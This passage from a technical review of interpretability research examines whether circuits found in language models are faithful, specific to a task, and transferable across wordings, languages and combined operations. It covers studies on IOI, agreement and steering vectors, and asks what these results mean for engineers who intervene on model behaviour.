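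A circuit that fails these tests can still matter more to the task than a random set of edges. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. For all four circuits from trained models, removing the circuit did more damage than removing an equally large random set of edges from the rest of the model. But the team could remove about half of the edges in the published Greater-Than circuit, and about a fifth of those in the published IOI circuit, with little effect on faithfulness.

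Passing the equivalence or independence test is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it means only that the test found no clear departure from the ideal. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often a flawed circuit would pass. They also found that the damage from removing a circuit can be a poor guide to its quality. Replacing the activity of the IOI or Greater-Than circuit with activity from contrasting prompts did more damage than replacing activity throughout the entire model.

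### Does the circuit belong to its task?

A circuit can pass a comparison with random edges because it contains parts that every task needs. Li and Subramani tested for this by removing the circuits of other tasks. They used five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easier and a harder set of school science questions.

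For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they scored the model's components and kept the top 10%. The task's circuit consists of the components kept on at least half of the prompts. They then repeated the process with individual neurons, the small units inside MLP blocks. They calculated three quantities.

Reuse measures how consistently the same parts appear from one prompt to the next:

> reuse = average share of a prompt's own circuit that is also in the task's circuit

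Necessity measures how much more damage the circuit's removal does than the removal of a random set with the same size and mix of component types:

> necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

The specificity gap compares the task's own circuit with the circuits of the other five tasks:

> specificity gap = drop in accuracy without the task's own circuit − average drop without another task's circuit

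Suppose a model answers 90% of addition problems correctly. Its accuracy falls to 80% when a random set of components is removed and to 35% when the addition circuit is removed, so necessity is (80 − 35) / 90 = 0.5. If removing another task's circuit lowers addition accuracy to 36% on average, the specificity gap is the difference between drops of 55 and 54 points, or 1 point. The circuit then has little to do with addition in particular, even though its necessity score looks like good evidence for it.

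Li and Subramani's actual results for whole components resembled this example when they used EAP-IG. With relevance patching (RelP), the gap was somewhat larger but necessity was much lower.

| Unit and method | Median reuse | Mean necessity | Mean specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Components, RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
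| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

Component circuits recur from prompt to prompt but are barely specific to a task. Disabling a neuron circuit harms its own task far more than other tasks, but most of the neurons that matter on one prompt do not matter on the next. Replacing activity with an average instead of zero led to the same conclusions.

The choice of discovery method affected component circuits more than the choice of task did. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, while EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23.

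This is partly because EAP-IG tends to select MLP blocks. In Gemma 2 2B, the top 10% is 24 components, and on average 20 to 24 of them were MLP blocks, out of the model's 26. Removing nearly every MLP block would probably break any task. The tiny gap is therefore partly due to the large size of the units, and does not show that the model lacks task-specific mechanisms. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits contained more attention heads, but 14 of the 17 components common to all six tasks were still MLP blocks.

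Li and Subramani also removed only the components that belonged to one task's circuit and not to another's. This isolated task-specific components only for addition, where removing them eliminated 95% of the model's accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For the other five tasks, removing the components damaged other tasks about as much as their own, or more.

In Gemma-2-2B, the only model where the researchers tested sparse autoencoder features, circuits built from these features were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent. On IOI, removing the 256 features that recurred across prompts left accuracy at 100%, but removing each prompt's own top features sharply lowered the probability of the correct name. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while those identifying the name vary from prompt to prompt.

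None of the six tasks involves writing a long answer or working through several steps, and larger models may have room for circuits that are both consistent and specific.

### What this means for an intervention

A circuit can be useful for control even if it is not unique. Méloux and colleagues note that someone with a practical aim may be satisfied with any explanation that predicts the model's behaviour and lets them change it. In the copying study, removing the circuit cut accuracy to zero in 69 of 75 cases and to less than half a percent in the rest, although each circuit was one of many that the search could have returned. An engineer who wanted to stop the copying on those prompts could have used any of them.

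The engineer cannot assume that the circuit includes every place where the model produces the behaviour. Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish three reasons why searches might return different circuits: noise in the search, several small subgraphs that describe the same computation equally well, and several independent pathways in the model itself. Their evidence supports the first two and leaves the third open. Independent pathways would be the most serious problem for control, including steering, because blocking one might change little, as with the Name Movers in the IOI circuit. To test for independent pathways, a researcher would have to remove several of the alternative circuits, separately and together, and see what the full model can still do.

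Counting shared edges is therefore also a poor way to compare circuits from two datasets or two versions of a model. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running each circuit on the other's prompts instead. They also advise extracting a circuit at least three times and keeping the edges that appear in most runs.

A lack of specificity is a more immediate problem than non-uniqueness. Disabling a component circuit like those EAP-IG found would damage many other abilities, even if it reliably stopped the target behaviour. Disabling a neuron circuit would damage them less but might miss the neurons that matter on a new prompt. Even a large specificity gap would not show whether the intervention is safe, because the gap compares how much disabling different circuits damages one task. An engineer also needs to know how much disabling one circuit damages every other task. In the addition result,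 the intervention reduced the model's accuracy on other tasks by a quarter.

These results apply most directly to interventions that remove whole components or edit their weights. Li and Subramani say the results apply less directly to methods that adjust a direction in the model's activity, because such methods can leave a shared component's other functions intact.

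## Changing the wording and sentence structure

The checks so far used prompts from the same templates that were used to find the circuit. Anyone relying on a circuit for refusal needs to know whether it still explains refusal when the wording changes. The causal evidence on this is thin. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 studies of how transformers handle syntax and found that only 19% used methods that intervene on the model. Most of the work was on English, and 30% of the results came from BERT, an early model used to analyse text rather than write it.

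### A test of transfer between variants

Rai and colleagues tested transfer directly by writing 32 variants of four tasks. Each variant keeps the relation between question and answer but changes something else. Some change the syntax, for example by making an IOI sentence passive. Others change the complexity by adding a third person or a longer list. The rest change the domain by replacing "Mary" and "John" with "Person X" and "Person Y".

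The tasks included IOI, addition, sequence completion and entity binding. In sequence completion, the model continues a repeated list of names. In entity binding, it reads that the key is in box A and the cup is in box B, then completes "Box A contains the". The models were GPT-2 small and the instruction-trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The team excluded each model from the tasks it did badly, so the addition results come only from Llama.

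For each variant, they ran EAP-IG on 600 prompts, kept the top 5% of edges and scored the circuit on 200 other prompts. They then scored each circuit on the other variants' prompts. For a circuit found on variant i and tested on variant j:

> shortfall = f(circuit from j, prompts from j) − f(circuit from i, prompts from j)

Here f is faithfulness. The comparison is with the test prompts' own circuit, because faithfulness scores from different sets of prompts have different baselines.

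A small shortfall can arise by chance, since 200 prompts are only a sample. To estimate how large a chance difference could be, the team drew two random resamples of a variant's test prompts, scored the variant's own circuit on both and recorded the difference. They did this 2,000 times and set the noise floor at the 95th percentile of the differences. A transfer fails if the shortfall exceeds the larger of the two variants' floors. The median floor was 5.6 percentage points and the highest was 21.9.

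The team made 136 comparisons between pairs of variants, counting each model separately and testing each pair in both directions.

| Task | Transferred both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs transferred both ways. But 101 of the 136 pairs came from entity binding, so the total mostly reflects that task, and the tasks differ a great deal.

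The largest losses in entity binding came from changing which item the question is about. Each prompt lists eight items in eight boxes, and the variants differ only in the position of the relevant box. In Qwen, the circuit for the first position scored 0.80 on prompts about that position and 0.27 on prompts about the eighth. (The paper's main text gives the first score as 0.93, but its full results give 0.80.) The circuit for the eighth position scored 0.93 on its own prompts and 1.22 on prompts about the first, so there was no shortfall in that direction.

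### How to read the failures

Rai and colleagues suggest that when transfer is one-way, one mechanism may include the other, or two different mechanisms may overlap. Another possible explanation is that one of the searches returned a poor circuit. In Qwen, the circuit found on lists of three items scored only 0.41 on its own test prompts, while the six circuits from other list lengths all scored at least 0.82 on the same prompts. That poor circuit accounts for six of the one-way results, so those results are weak evidence about whether the model handles short and long lists differently.

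The noise floor does not account for this, because it resamples the test prompts but keeps the circuit fixed. Repeating the search also changes the circuit. When the team ran the search on separate halves of one variant's data, the two circuits had an overlap of 0.58, barely above the median of 0.55 for pairs of variants that transferred in one direction.

The test is also lenient because a circuit fails only if it scores too low. In Qwen, the circuit from eight-item lists scored 1.98 on two-item lists and passed, even though a score so far above 1 means that it described the model badly.

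The seven pairs that failed in both directions are better evidence of separate mechanisms. Three involve the last of the eight positions in entity binding. One compares, in Llama, IOI sentences with three people and IOI sentences with an extra clause about one of the two people. The other three are the switch from names to letters, which failed both ways in every model. The names-to-letters result does not depend on EAP-IG. When the team patched every edge individually in GPT-2 small, the names circuit scored 0.62 on letters, compared with 0.90 for the letters circuit, and the letters circuit scored 0.65 on names, compared with 0.94 for the names circuit.

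These failures were partial. The transferred circuits scored between 0.39 and 0.96 across the seven pairs, and some shortfalls barely exceeded the noise floor (5.9 points against 5.3 in one case).

Some rewording made almost no difference. In Llama, the circuit for "10 + 50 =" scored 1.00 on "What is the addition of 20 and 40? Answer:", slightly higher than that question's own circuit. No addition circuit fell more than about 3 points short on any variant, so the two one-way results for addition are due to very low noise floors rather than serious failures.

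For addition, the numbers may matter more than the words around them. Sun scored the edges of Gemma-2-2B on 64 kinds of addition problem, one for each combination of lengths from one to eight digits. Sun then grouped problems with similar edge rankings and found about five families, such as problems with two equally long numbers. Accuracy fell gradually within a family and sharply between families. The number of families depends on the similarity cutoff, though, and a looser cutoff merges them all into one. Sun compared only the rankings and did not run one family's circuit on another's problems, so the result does not show how much faithfulness would be lost. Rai and colleagues could not have seen this effect, because they used only numbers that are single tokens in Llama.

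### When one circuit contains two mechanisms

Rai and colleagues found that a circuit can score well even when it was found on a mix of prompts that rely on different mechanisms. They built datasets with 300 prompts from one task and 300 from another, then ran the usual search.

In Llama, the addition circuit had a faithfulness score of −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit scored 0.12 on addition, so neither explained the other task. The circuit from the mixed dataset scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, compared with 0.92 and 0.60 for the single-task circuits on their own tasks, with the same number of edges. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 15% came only from the addition circuit, 55% only from the entity-binding circuit and 28% from both. The mixed circuit was largely two circuits joined together, which could not be seen from its faithfulness scores.

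With EAP-IG, mixed circuits did reasonably well on both tasks in all ten combinations of model and task pair. With plain EAP, they did so in seven of nine. In one of the exceptions, the mixed circuit was faithful on addition but scored only 0.08 on entity binding, so the search had effectively found a circuit for addition alone.

The prompts used to find a circuit need not be evenly mixed. In GPT-2 small, a circuit found on mixed prompts recovered 88% of the score of a dedicated indirect object identification (IOI) circuit once IOI prompts made up 30% of the data. But Rai and colleagues warn that the search may only partly recover a mechanism that few of the prompts use. A circuit for refusal might therefore look faithful on average while missing most of what produces refusals of one unusual kind of request.

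Their remedy is to score every edge separately for each prompt, group prompts whose important edges are similar, and then find one circuit per group. On a GPT-2 dataset that mixed IOI with sequence completion, this produced seven groups, each with prompts from only one task.

Grouping worked less well within a task. For the seven pairs of variants whose circuits had not transferred in either direction, all of the IOI prompts and 87–99% of the entity-binding prompts landed in groups dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random groups. But the groups' circuits clearly covered different variants in only four of the seven pairs, compared with two for random groups. For pairs that had transferred in one or both directions, grouping was not consistently better than chance. The team also specified the number of groups, which a researcher with real user prompts would not know. They leave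 open how to assign a new prompt to a group, which an engineer with several circuits would have to do before deciding where to intervene.

### The same head with different inputs

A model can also use the same components in different ways for two prompts. Franco and colleagues applied their method for tracing single prompts to IOI sentences with 15 wordings and two name orders. The recipient comes first in "Mary and John went to the store, John gave" and second in "John and Mary went to the store, John gave". They compared the circuits by their edges and by the signals those edges carried, then grouped similar circuits.

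In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two distinct groups, one for each name order, and the wording made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, they fell into many smaller groups that depended on the wording. A researcher who varied only the wording or only the name order would have missed the main variation in one of the two models. The changes that matter for one model are therefore a poor guide to those that matter for another.

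For example, one of GPT-2's Name Mover Heads uses different signals to find the recipient's name in the two orders. When the recipient comes second, four earlier heads mark the name with a signal that an automated procedure described as "second item in a parallel pair". When the recipient comes first, the second name is the wrong person, and the head relies on more general cues about repeated structure. Another language model wrote and judged these descriptions of the signals, so Franco and colleagues treat them as suggestive.

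Rai and colleagues' scores for GPT-2 fit this pattern in only one direction. The circuit for recipient-first sentences scored 0.52 on recipient-second sentences, while the circuit for recipient-second sentences scored 0.85 on them. On recipient-first sentences, the recipient-second circuit scored only 0.04 lower than the recipient-first circuit.

An intervention that disables the Name Mover Head would affect both kinds of sentence, but one that removes the "second item" signal would probably leave recipient-first sentences unchanged.

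### Ordinary sentences where the IOI circuit fails

A circuit can also give the wrong answer on particular sentences from its own template. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the sentences on which the IOI circuit behaves least like GPT-2 small. They paired each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 others that supplied the activations for the ablated edges, and measured the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and the circuit's for all million combinations.

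One of the worst prompts was "Then, Erica and Justin went to the house. Justin gave a kiss to". The full model's top answer was "Erica" by a wide margin, while the circuit's top answer in most of the worst pairings was "them". This is a harsh test, because the substituted activity came from sentences about other people, places and objects. The researchers defend it by arguing that the published explanation of the circuit does not depend on the place or the object.

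They also ran a milder version, in which the second prompt had the same place and object as the first. The average divergence fell from 5.15 to 0.59, and 99% of the combinations scored below 2.49, but the highest score was 8.83. In each of the ten worst cases, the full model predicted the recipient and the circuit predicted the giver. In one, Alicia and Steven have fun at a hospital, Steven gives a kiss, and the circuit predicted "Steven" as the person who receives it.

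Seven of those ten cases involve a kiss or a necklace, two of the eight possible objects in the dataset. The researchers suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit are inactive in most contexts but become active when the object is romantic, though they did not identify any such parts. They also note that eight objects are very few and that the circuit may do badly on untested ones.

The Greater-Than circuit did much better. Its highest divergence in the milder test was 0.60. Even in the harsher test, the circuit's top answer matched the full model's in each of its ten worst cases.

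An engineer who wants to bound such failures needs to know how many prompts to test. The paper derives this number from the chance that a bound based on sampled prompts is too low. If the engineer uses the 96th percentile of the sampled divergences as an upper bound on the true 95th percentile, the bound is too low only when at least 96% of the sampled prompts come from the lowest 95% of the distribution. With 1,282 independent prompts, the chance of this is at most 5%. Bounding the 99.9th percentile with 99.9% confidence and a margin of 0.05 percentage points takes 31,236 prompts. These guarantees cover only prompts drawn in the same way as the sample, not wordings that the template cannot produce.

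### An agreement circuit that transfers widely

The most encouraging result on wording concerns subject-verb agreement. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) studied how Pythia-1b chooses between "is" and "are" after phrases like "The guard near the doctors". The model has to match the verb to "guard" and ignore "doctors".

Yao and colleagues' circuit has 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten neurons at the subject respond strongly to plural nouns and weakly to singular ones. The head carries this information to the last token, where the other eight neurons raise or lower the scores of the verb forms. A second head and some neurons at the preposition also carry information about number, so they do not claim that this circuit is the whole mechanism.

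To test the circuit, they took pairs of sentences that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, and copied the circuit's activity from one sentence into the other. They measured the model's preference between the two verb forms as a gap G, the log-probability of the form that fits the original sentence minus that of the other form.

> sufficiency = (G before the swap − G after the swap) / (G before the swap − G on the other sentence)

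On the original template, swapping the activity of 18 neurons and one head changed G from 3.48 to −2.29. Replacing the subject itself took G to −3.48. Sufficiency was therefore (3.48 + 2.29) / (3.48 + 3.48), or 83%.

| Change to the sentence | Example | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | The guard near the doctors | 83% |
| Relative clause about the subject | The guard that liked the doctor | 89% |
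| Relative clause with its own subject | The guard that the doctor liked | 80% |
| No second noun | The guard | 78% |
| Opening phrase | At the office, the guard near the doctors | 85% |
| Two adjectives before the second noun | The guard near the respected senior doctors | 88% |
| Sentences from Wikipedia | The walls of the nave | 82% |
| Adverb before the verb | The guard near the doctors often | 42% |

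The circuit also worked with 13 new subjects (82%) and 36 new pairs of verb forms (85%). The result on natural text is narrow because the team chose 80 sentences that mostly consist of a noun and a prepositional phrase, much like the original template.

The swap clearly failed only on the sentences with an adverb. The model handled these sentences well before the swap, with a gap of 3.70. Afterwards the gap was still 0.56, so on average the model still favoured the original verb form. Using the circuit to control agreement would therefore have worked on every other row of the table but failed here because of one common word. Yao and colleagues suggest that the eight neurons at the end of the circuit may work only when the verb directly follows a noun phrase. Other neurons may do the same job after an adverb, but the team has not yet looked for them.

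### Why some circuits transfer and others do not

The results differ partly because the tests differ. Yao and colleagues swap the circuit's activity and leave the rest of the model running, whereas Rai and colleagues ablate 95% of the edges and test whether the remaining 5% can do the task alone. The agreement circuit might do worse under the second test. The two teams also set different standards for success. Rai and colleagues count a shortfall of a few points as a failure if it exceeds the noise floor, while Yao and colleagues count a drop from 83% to 78% as successful transfer.

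The task probably matters too. Agreement depends on a single distinction, singular or plural, and Yao and colleagues found that one direction in the head's output had about as much effect as the whole head. In IOI and entity binding, the model must pick one item out of several, and it seems to do so partly by position or order. A mechanism that finds "the second item" cannot work when the answer comes first. In Qwen's entity-binding circuits, both transfer and edge overlap declined as the positions moved further apart, as we would expect if the mechanisms depend on position.

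Some changes to the last token before the answer did little harm. In Llama, the circuit from active, recipient-first IOI sentences scored 0.85 on passive ones ending in "by", against 0.88 for the passive circuit, and the addition circuits worked whether the prompt ended in "=" or "Answer:". Closeness to the answer therefore may not be enough to explain the harm done by the adverb, which comes immediately before the verb, or by the switch from names to letters, which puts the word "Person" immediately before the answer.

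The difficulty of the original prompts may be a more useful guide to whether a circuit finding will carry over to new wording. In Llama, the circuit from IOI sentences with three people scored 0.98 on sentences with two, but the two-person circuit scored only 0.57 on sentences with three. Yao and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they copied activity between templates: activity from the more complex sentences worked well in the simplest ones (85–93%), but activity from the simplest sentences worked poorly in the others (53–59%). A researcher looking for a refusal circuit might therefore do better starting with long, indirect requests than with blunt one-line ones, although none of these studies tested refusal. Harder prompts are not always enough, since Llama's three-person circuit still fell short on two-person sentences with an extra clause.

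## Changing the language

Translating a prompt replaces nearly all of its tokens and often changes the word order, so it is usually a harder test of a circuit than rewording the prompt in the same language. Someone who found a refusal circuit using English prompts would need to know whether intervening on it also works in the other languages the assistant handles.

### Shared components and transferred interventions

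Researchers can find the important components in each language and compare them, or they can derive an intervention in one language and apply it in another. Only applying the intervention gives direct evidence about control. A component can matter in both English and Spanish but carry different information in each, so an edit based on its English activity might do nothing in Spanish or have an unintended effect.

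Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, compared components across 29 languages in five model families. The models had to supply the right verb form after a prompt like "Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: she". The team patched each attention head's activity between prompts with different pronouns to map how much each head mattered in each language. The maps were more alike for two languages that both change the verb to match the subject than for one that does and one that doesn't. In the third person singular, where English verbs also change ("speaks"), the English map became more similar to those of languages that change the verb. How much two languages share components therefore seems to depend partly on whether both require the same grammatical operation.

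The heads that mattered in two languages also divided their attention similarly between the pronoun, the verb and the rest of the prompt, with an average similarity of about 0.93. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rest of the prompt received about 70% of the attention in languages with agreement. The team did not test whether activity from one language worked in another.

Franco and colleagues traced IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese in mGPT, a multilingual model, and found the same components in use. The signals passed between those components were not fully shared. When the comparison included these signals, the circuits grouped first by name order and then by language. As with name order in GPT-2 small, an edit that removes a signal found in English might therefore not work in the other languages.

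### An early case: English and Spanish agreement

Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, transferred an intervention between English and Spanish. They studied how Google's Gemma 2B makes verbs agree with their subjects, and found that one attention head in layer 13 had the largest effect in both languages. The head's output varied mainly along one direction, with singular subjects at one end and plural subjects at the other. Later neurons responded to this signal. In both languages, the most important of these neurons raised the scores of plural verbs when its activity was positive and of singular verbs when it was negative.

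The researchers took the direction from English sentences and added it to the head's output on Spanish sentences with singular subjects. On average, the model then preferred the plural verb. Subtracting the direction from sentences with plural subjects had the opposite effect. In the example they show, the other top predictions hardly changed, which is some evidence that the edit was specific.

Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 2B had a similar head. In Gemma 2 2B, however, the English direction fully reversed the Spanish preference for plural subjects but only weakened it for singular ones. The study covers only one model family and two fairly similar languages.

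### Syntactic interventions in fifteen languages

*Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues, August 2026) extended this kind of test to fifteen languages and three constructions, though not every construction exists in every language.

| Construction | Contrasting sentences and their next words | Languages |
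|---|---|---|
| Number agreement | "The man near the cabinet" (is) / "The men near the cabinet" (are) | 12 |
| Pronoun gender | "James lied because" (he) / "Mary lied because" (she) | 13 |
| Embedded question | "I know that she saw" (the) / "I know what she saw" (full stop) | 7 |

In the last construction, "what" already supplies the object of "saw", so the sentence can end there.

For each language, layer and position in the sentence, the team trained a direction *a* that could switch the model's prediction. If *b* is the model's activity on one sentence and *s* is its activity on the contrasting sentence, the edit is:

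> new activity = b + (s·a − b·a) a

Here s·a and b·a measure how far each activity extends along *a*. The edit replaces only the value along that direction. To test transfer from English to Italian, the team learned *a* from English sentences and used it to edit Italian ones. Both *b* and *s* came from Italian, so the test shows whether the direction transfers, but not whether a value chosen in English would suit Italian.

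Two controls tested cases where the edit should have no effect. The first kept the same sentences but scored unrelated next words, such as "dog" and "run". If a direction shifted those scores, it would be disturbing the output in general instead of changing number. The second took a direction from one construction and applied it to sentences with another, such as a number direction applied to the pronoun sentences.

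Transfer between languages exceeded both controls in every model, for every construction and at every position tested. The team also checked whether the directions were tied to particular words, for example by scoring "has" and "have" in place of "is" and "are". For number agreement, transfer still exceeded both controls in all four models. For embedded questions, transfer was always higher than the controls, but the difference from the unrelated-word control was statistically significant in only four of twelve combinations of model and position. The evidence for a shared grammatical mechanism is therefore weaker for embedded questions. Boguraev and colleagues suggest that the small number of languages and the way they scaled the scores may explain the weaker result.

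At all nine positions, transfer was stronger between languages with more similar grammar. Language family predicted transfer less consistently. Transfer within a family was significantly stronger than transfer in general for some agreement tests, but never for embedded questions. Languages with different scripts also shared directions, so shared tokens cannot fully explain the transfer.

Two of the models were built to be multilingual: mGPT was trained on 61 languages and tiny-aya on more than 70. The other two were small Llama 3.2 models, trained on general web data without that aim. All four showed transfer, so a model does not seem to need deliberately multilingual training to develop shared grammatical directions. But the team did not test whether the multilingual models transferred more, and the models differ in size and design.

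Overall, transfer did not differ significantly with model size, but grammatical similarity mattered more in larger models at three of the six agreement positions. If that continued at larger scales, English interventions might become less reliable in grammatically distant languages. However, the models tested had only 1 to 3.4 billion parameters, which is little basis for predicting this. An edit that exceeds its control has only moved probabilities further than the control did, and an engineer would also need to know how often the edit changes the model's answer.

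### Opposites in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The best evidence from a deployed model comes from Lindsey and colleagues, who studied Claude 3.5 Haiku using attribution graphs, which map a model's computation on one prompt. The model completed "The opposite of 'small' is" in English, French and Chinese. The graphs suggested that it combined the operation (finding an opposite), the word to apply it to, and the output language. The researchers changed each of these separately.

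- They suppressed the features for opposites and activated features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt. The model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt.
- They replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, also from an English prompt. The model gave the opposite of "hot" in the right language.
- They replaced the features that detect the prompt's language with those for another language. The model gave the opposite of "small" in the new language.

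The synonym edit only worked when the features were set to unnaturally high activity. The researchers used six times their activity on the synonym prompt, although the edit began to work at about four times in all three languages. English also had a special role, because the shared features for largeness often had stronger direct effects on English words than on French or Chinese ones.

These edits changed a one-word answer to a single question in three widely used languages. Even on these prompts, of the 27 features in the parts of the graph labelled as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to remain in all three simplified graphs.

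To estimate more generally how much languages share features, the researchers compared paragraphs with their translations, dividing the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either. The overlap was highest in the middle layers and low near the input and output, where the model processes particular words. It was also higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between languages with different scripts. Anthropic reported that the proportion of shared features was more than twice as high in Haiku. The comparison covers only two models, and it measures shared activity, not whether edits transfer better in the larger one.

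In a preliminary follow-up in September 2025, Anthropic researchers found that the overlap between languages grew with longer samples. The last sentences of matching English and French paragraphs shared more features than the first sentences did, while in unrelated paragraphs the last sentences shared fewer than the first. The researchers infer that the model builds a fuller representation of the meaning as it processes more text. Tests with short prompts may therefore underestimate how much a model's features overlap between languages.

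### Steering from English into other languages

Steering studies test control more directly and on longer outputs, usually without identifying a circuit. Researchers typically average the model's activity separately over examples with and without some property, then add the difference between the averages to the model's activity as it generates text.

*Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (Laurent, Al Kautsar and colleagues, 2026) derived such a vector from positive and negative English words and applied it to neutral prompts in 11 languages. The three models tested had 3 to 4 billion parameters and had not been trained as assistants. An output counted as a success only if it had the intended sentiment and stayed in the prompt's language.

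| Language | Gemma 3 | Qwen3 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 95.0% | 44.5% | 66.4% |
| German | 90.7% | 45.4% | 53.8% |
| Indonesian | 82.3% | 42.9% | 38.6% |
| Basque | 54.7% | 9.2% | 19.6% |
| Hausa | 54.6% | 1.8% | 9.3% |
| Javanese | 37.8% | 10.2% | 4.7% |
| Sundanese | 25.6% | 4.7% | 7.5% |

These figures are somewhat inflated because the team reported the best of three layer choices for each language and model. Even so, the English vector mostly failed in Hausa, Javanese and Sundanese in models other than Gemma.

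The team also built a vector from words in all 11 languages. In Gemma this raised success from 54.7% to 60.7% in Basque and from 54.6% to 58.9% in Hausa. Laurent and colleagues conclude that multilingual vectors are better for languages with less training data, but in Qwen and Llama the change for the three lowest-resource languages was between −1.6 and +1.0 points, so using English as the source does not seem to be the main problem in those two models.

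Another problem was that strengthening the English vector often made the output incoherent, particularly in Qwen and Llama. The multilingual vector was generally more stable but could still be too strong. In Gemma, its size was about 5,000, compared with about 2,000 for the model's normal activity on Javanese. The researchers suggest scaling the intervention to each language but did not test this.

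*Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tried to make models use more metaphors, idioms, irony and sarcasm, testing six languages and four models of up to 32 billion parameters. Across 408 combinations in which the steering vector came from a different language than the output, steering raised the share of outputs with the intended figure of speech from 12.1% to 20.4%. The share showed a statistically significant increase in 233 combinations and a significant decrease in 6. The average gain was 17.2 percentage points for metaphor but only 1.0 for sarcasm.

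A vector from another language sometimes worked better than the target language's own. In Qwen3-8B, the share of German outputs with the intended figure of speech rose from 7.8% to 20.2% with German vectors and to 27.2% with vectors from other languages. Liu and colleagues then removed the part of each language's vector that it shared with the average of the others. The remainder worked less well than the full vector in all 24 combinations of model and language, so much of the effect came from the shared part. That part may not represent figures of speech alone, because the team had contrasted figurative examples with image captions, which also differ in style and genre.

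Other work also finds that transfer depends on how similar the languages are. *Improving Multilingual Language Models by Aligning Representations through Steering* (2025) reports that a steering vector transferred less well the further apart the model's representations of two languages were. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) reports successful transfer between related languages but some failures to transfer between tasks. Gidi and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the structure underlying safety behaviours is partly shared across languages.

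### How tokens and training data distort the tests

Activation patching works most cleanly when two prompts have matching tokens at matching positions. Tokenisers often split words into more pieces when the language was rarer in their training text, and two forms of one verb may split differently. Ferrando and Costa-jussà therefore removed Spanish words that took more than one token, and chose Gemma partly because its large vocabulary left more words to use. Gidi and colleagues kept only verbs whose two forms differed only in the last token. Such filters make the comparison cleaner, but the remaining words may be unusually common or regular. In French, "que" and "il" can merge into one token, "qu'il", so Boguraev and colleagues had to test the interventions for two sentence positions at the same token.

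Gidi and colleagues also removed prompts that the model got wrong, then dropped any combination of model and language with fewer than 50 prompts left, which reduced their 34 languages to 29. This is sensible for studying how a model succeeds at agreement, but it excludes the languages and words where the model is weakest, which a deployed assistant still has to handle. The gap in ability between languages is large. In the studies that Graichen and colleagues reviewed, accuracy on syntax rose by about 7 percentage points with each step up a scale of digital language support.

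A failed transfer may therefore occur because the model is weak in the language, not because it uses a different mechanism there. In Qwen3-8B, vectors from other languages did not increase figurative language in Bengali (1.1% before and 0.6% after). Yet vectors derived from Bengali raised the rate in other languages by 18.9 points on average, so the model had learned a usable direction from Bengali text. When Liu and colleagues simply asked Qwen3-8B for a figure of speech in Bengali, it succeeded 20.8% of the time. Ministral, in which steering into Bengali did work, succeeded 61.1% of the time.

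Automatic scoring adds another source of error. Laurent and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to judge sentiment and warn that it may be unreliable in Javanese and Sundanese. Their word lists were also machine-translated from English and kept the English ratings, so a vector could succeed by an English standard of positivity that Javanese speakers would not share.

If an intervention derived from English examples fails in another language, an engineer could derive it again from examples in that language, adjust its strength, and prompt the model directly for the behaviour. Fluent speakers could judge a sample of the results. If the new version works, the problem was probably the English direction or its strength. If the direct prompt fails, the model may not be able to produce the behaviour reliably in that language, and locating the circuit more precisely is unlikely to help.

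## Combining several operations in one task

Deployed assistants often have to do several things in one task. For example, to refuse a harmful request in a pasted Spanish document, an assistant has to read the Spanish, work out what the request would achieve and then decline. A refusal circuit found on one-line English requests may cover only the last step. In the longer task, the model might reuse that circuit unchanged, use it differently or bypass it. An intervention on the circuit is likely to carry over only if the model reuses it unchanged.

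A model that can do each step of a task may still fail to combine them. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) tested tasks such as finding a book's author and then the author's birth year. When the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 got every step right separately, it got the combination wrong in 20–100% of cases, depending on the task. On four representative tasks, this failure rate fell from 72% in the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 to 39% in the 405-billion-parameter one. It was 18% for OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons in text before answering. These prompts contained only worked examples, and failures declined faster with model size when the prompts also included an explicit instruction.

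### Joining circuits for string operations

In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) found a circuit for each of ten operations on strings of symbols, then tried combining the circuits. Six operations act on one string: copy it, reverse it, repeat it, echo its last symbol, swap its first and last symbols, or shift its first symbol to the end. The other four join two strings in either order or delete one of them.

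The model is an encoder-decoder with about 58 million parameters. One half reads the input and the other writes the output. The team trained the model from scratch on about 83,000 examples of these operations and their combinations, so it had never processed ordinary language.

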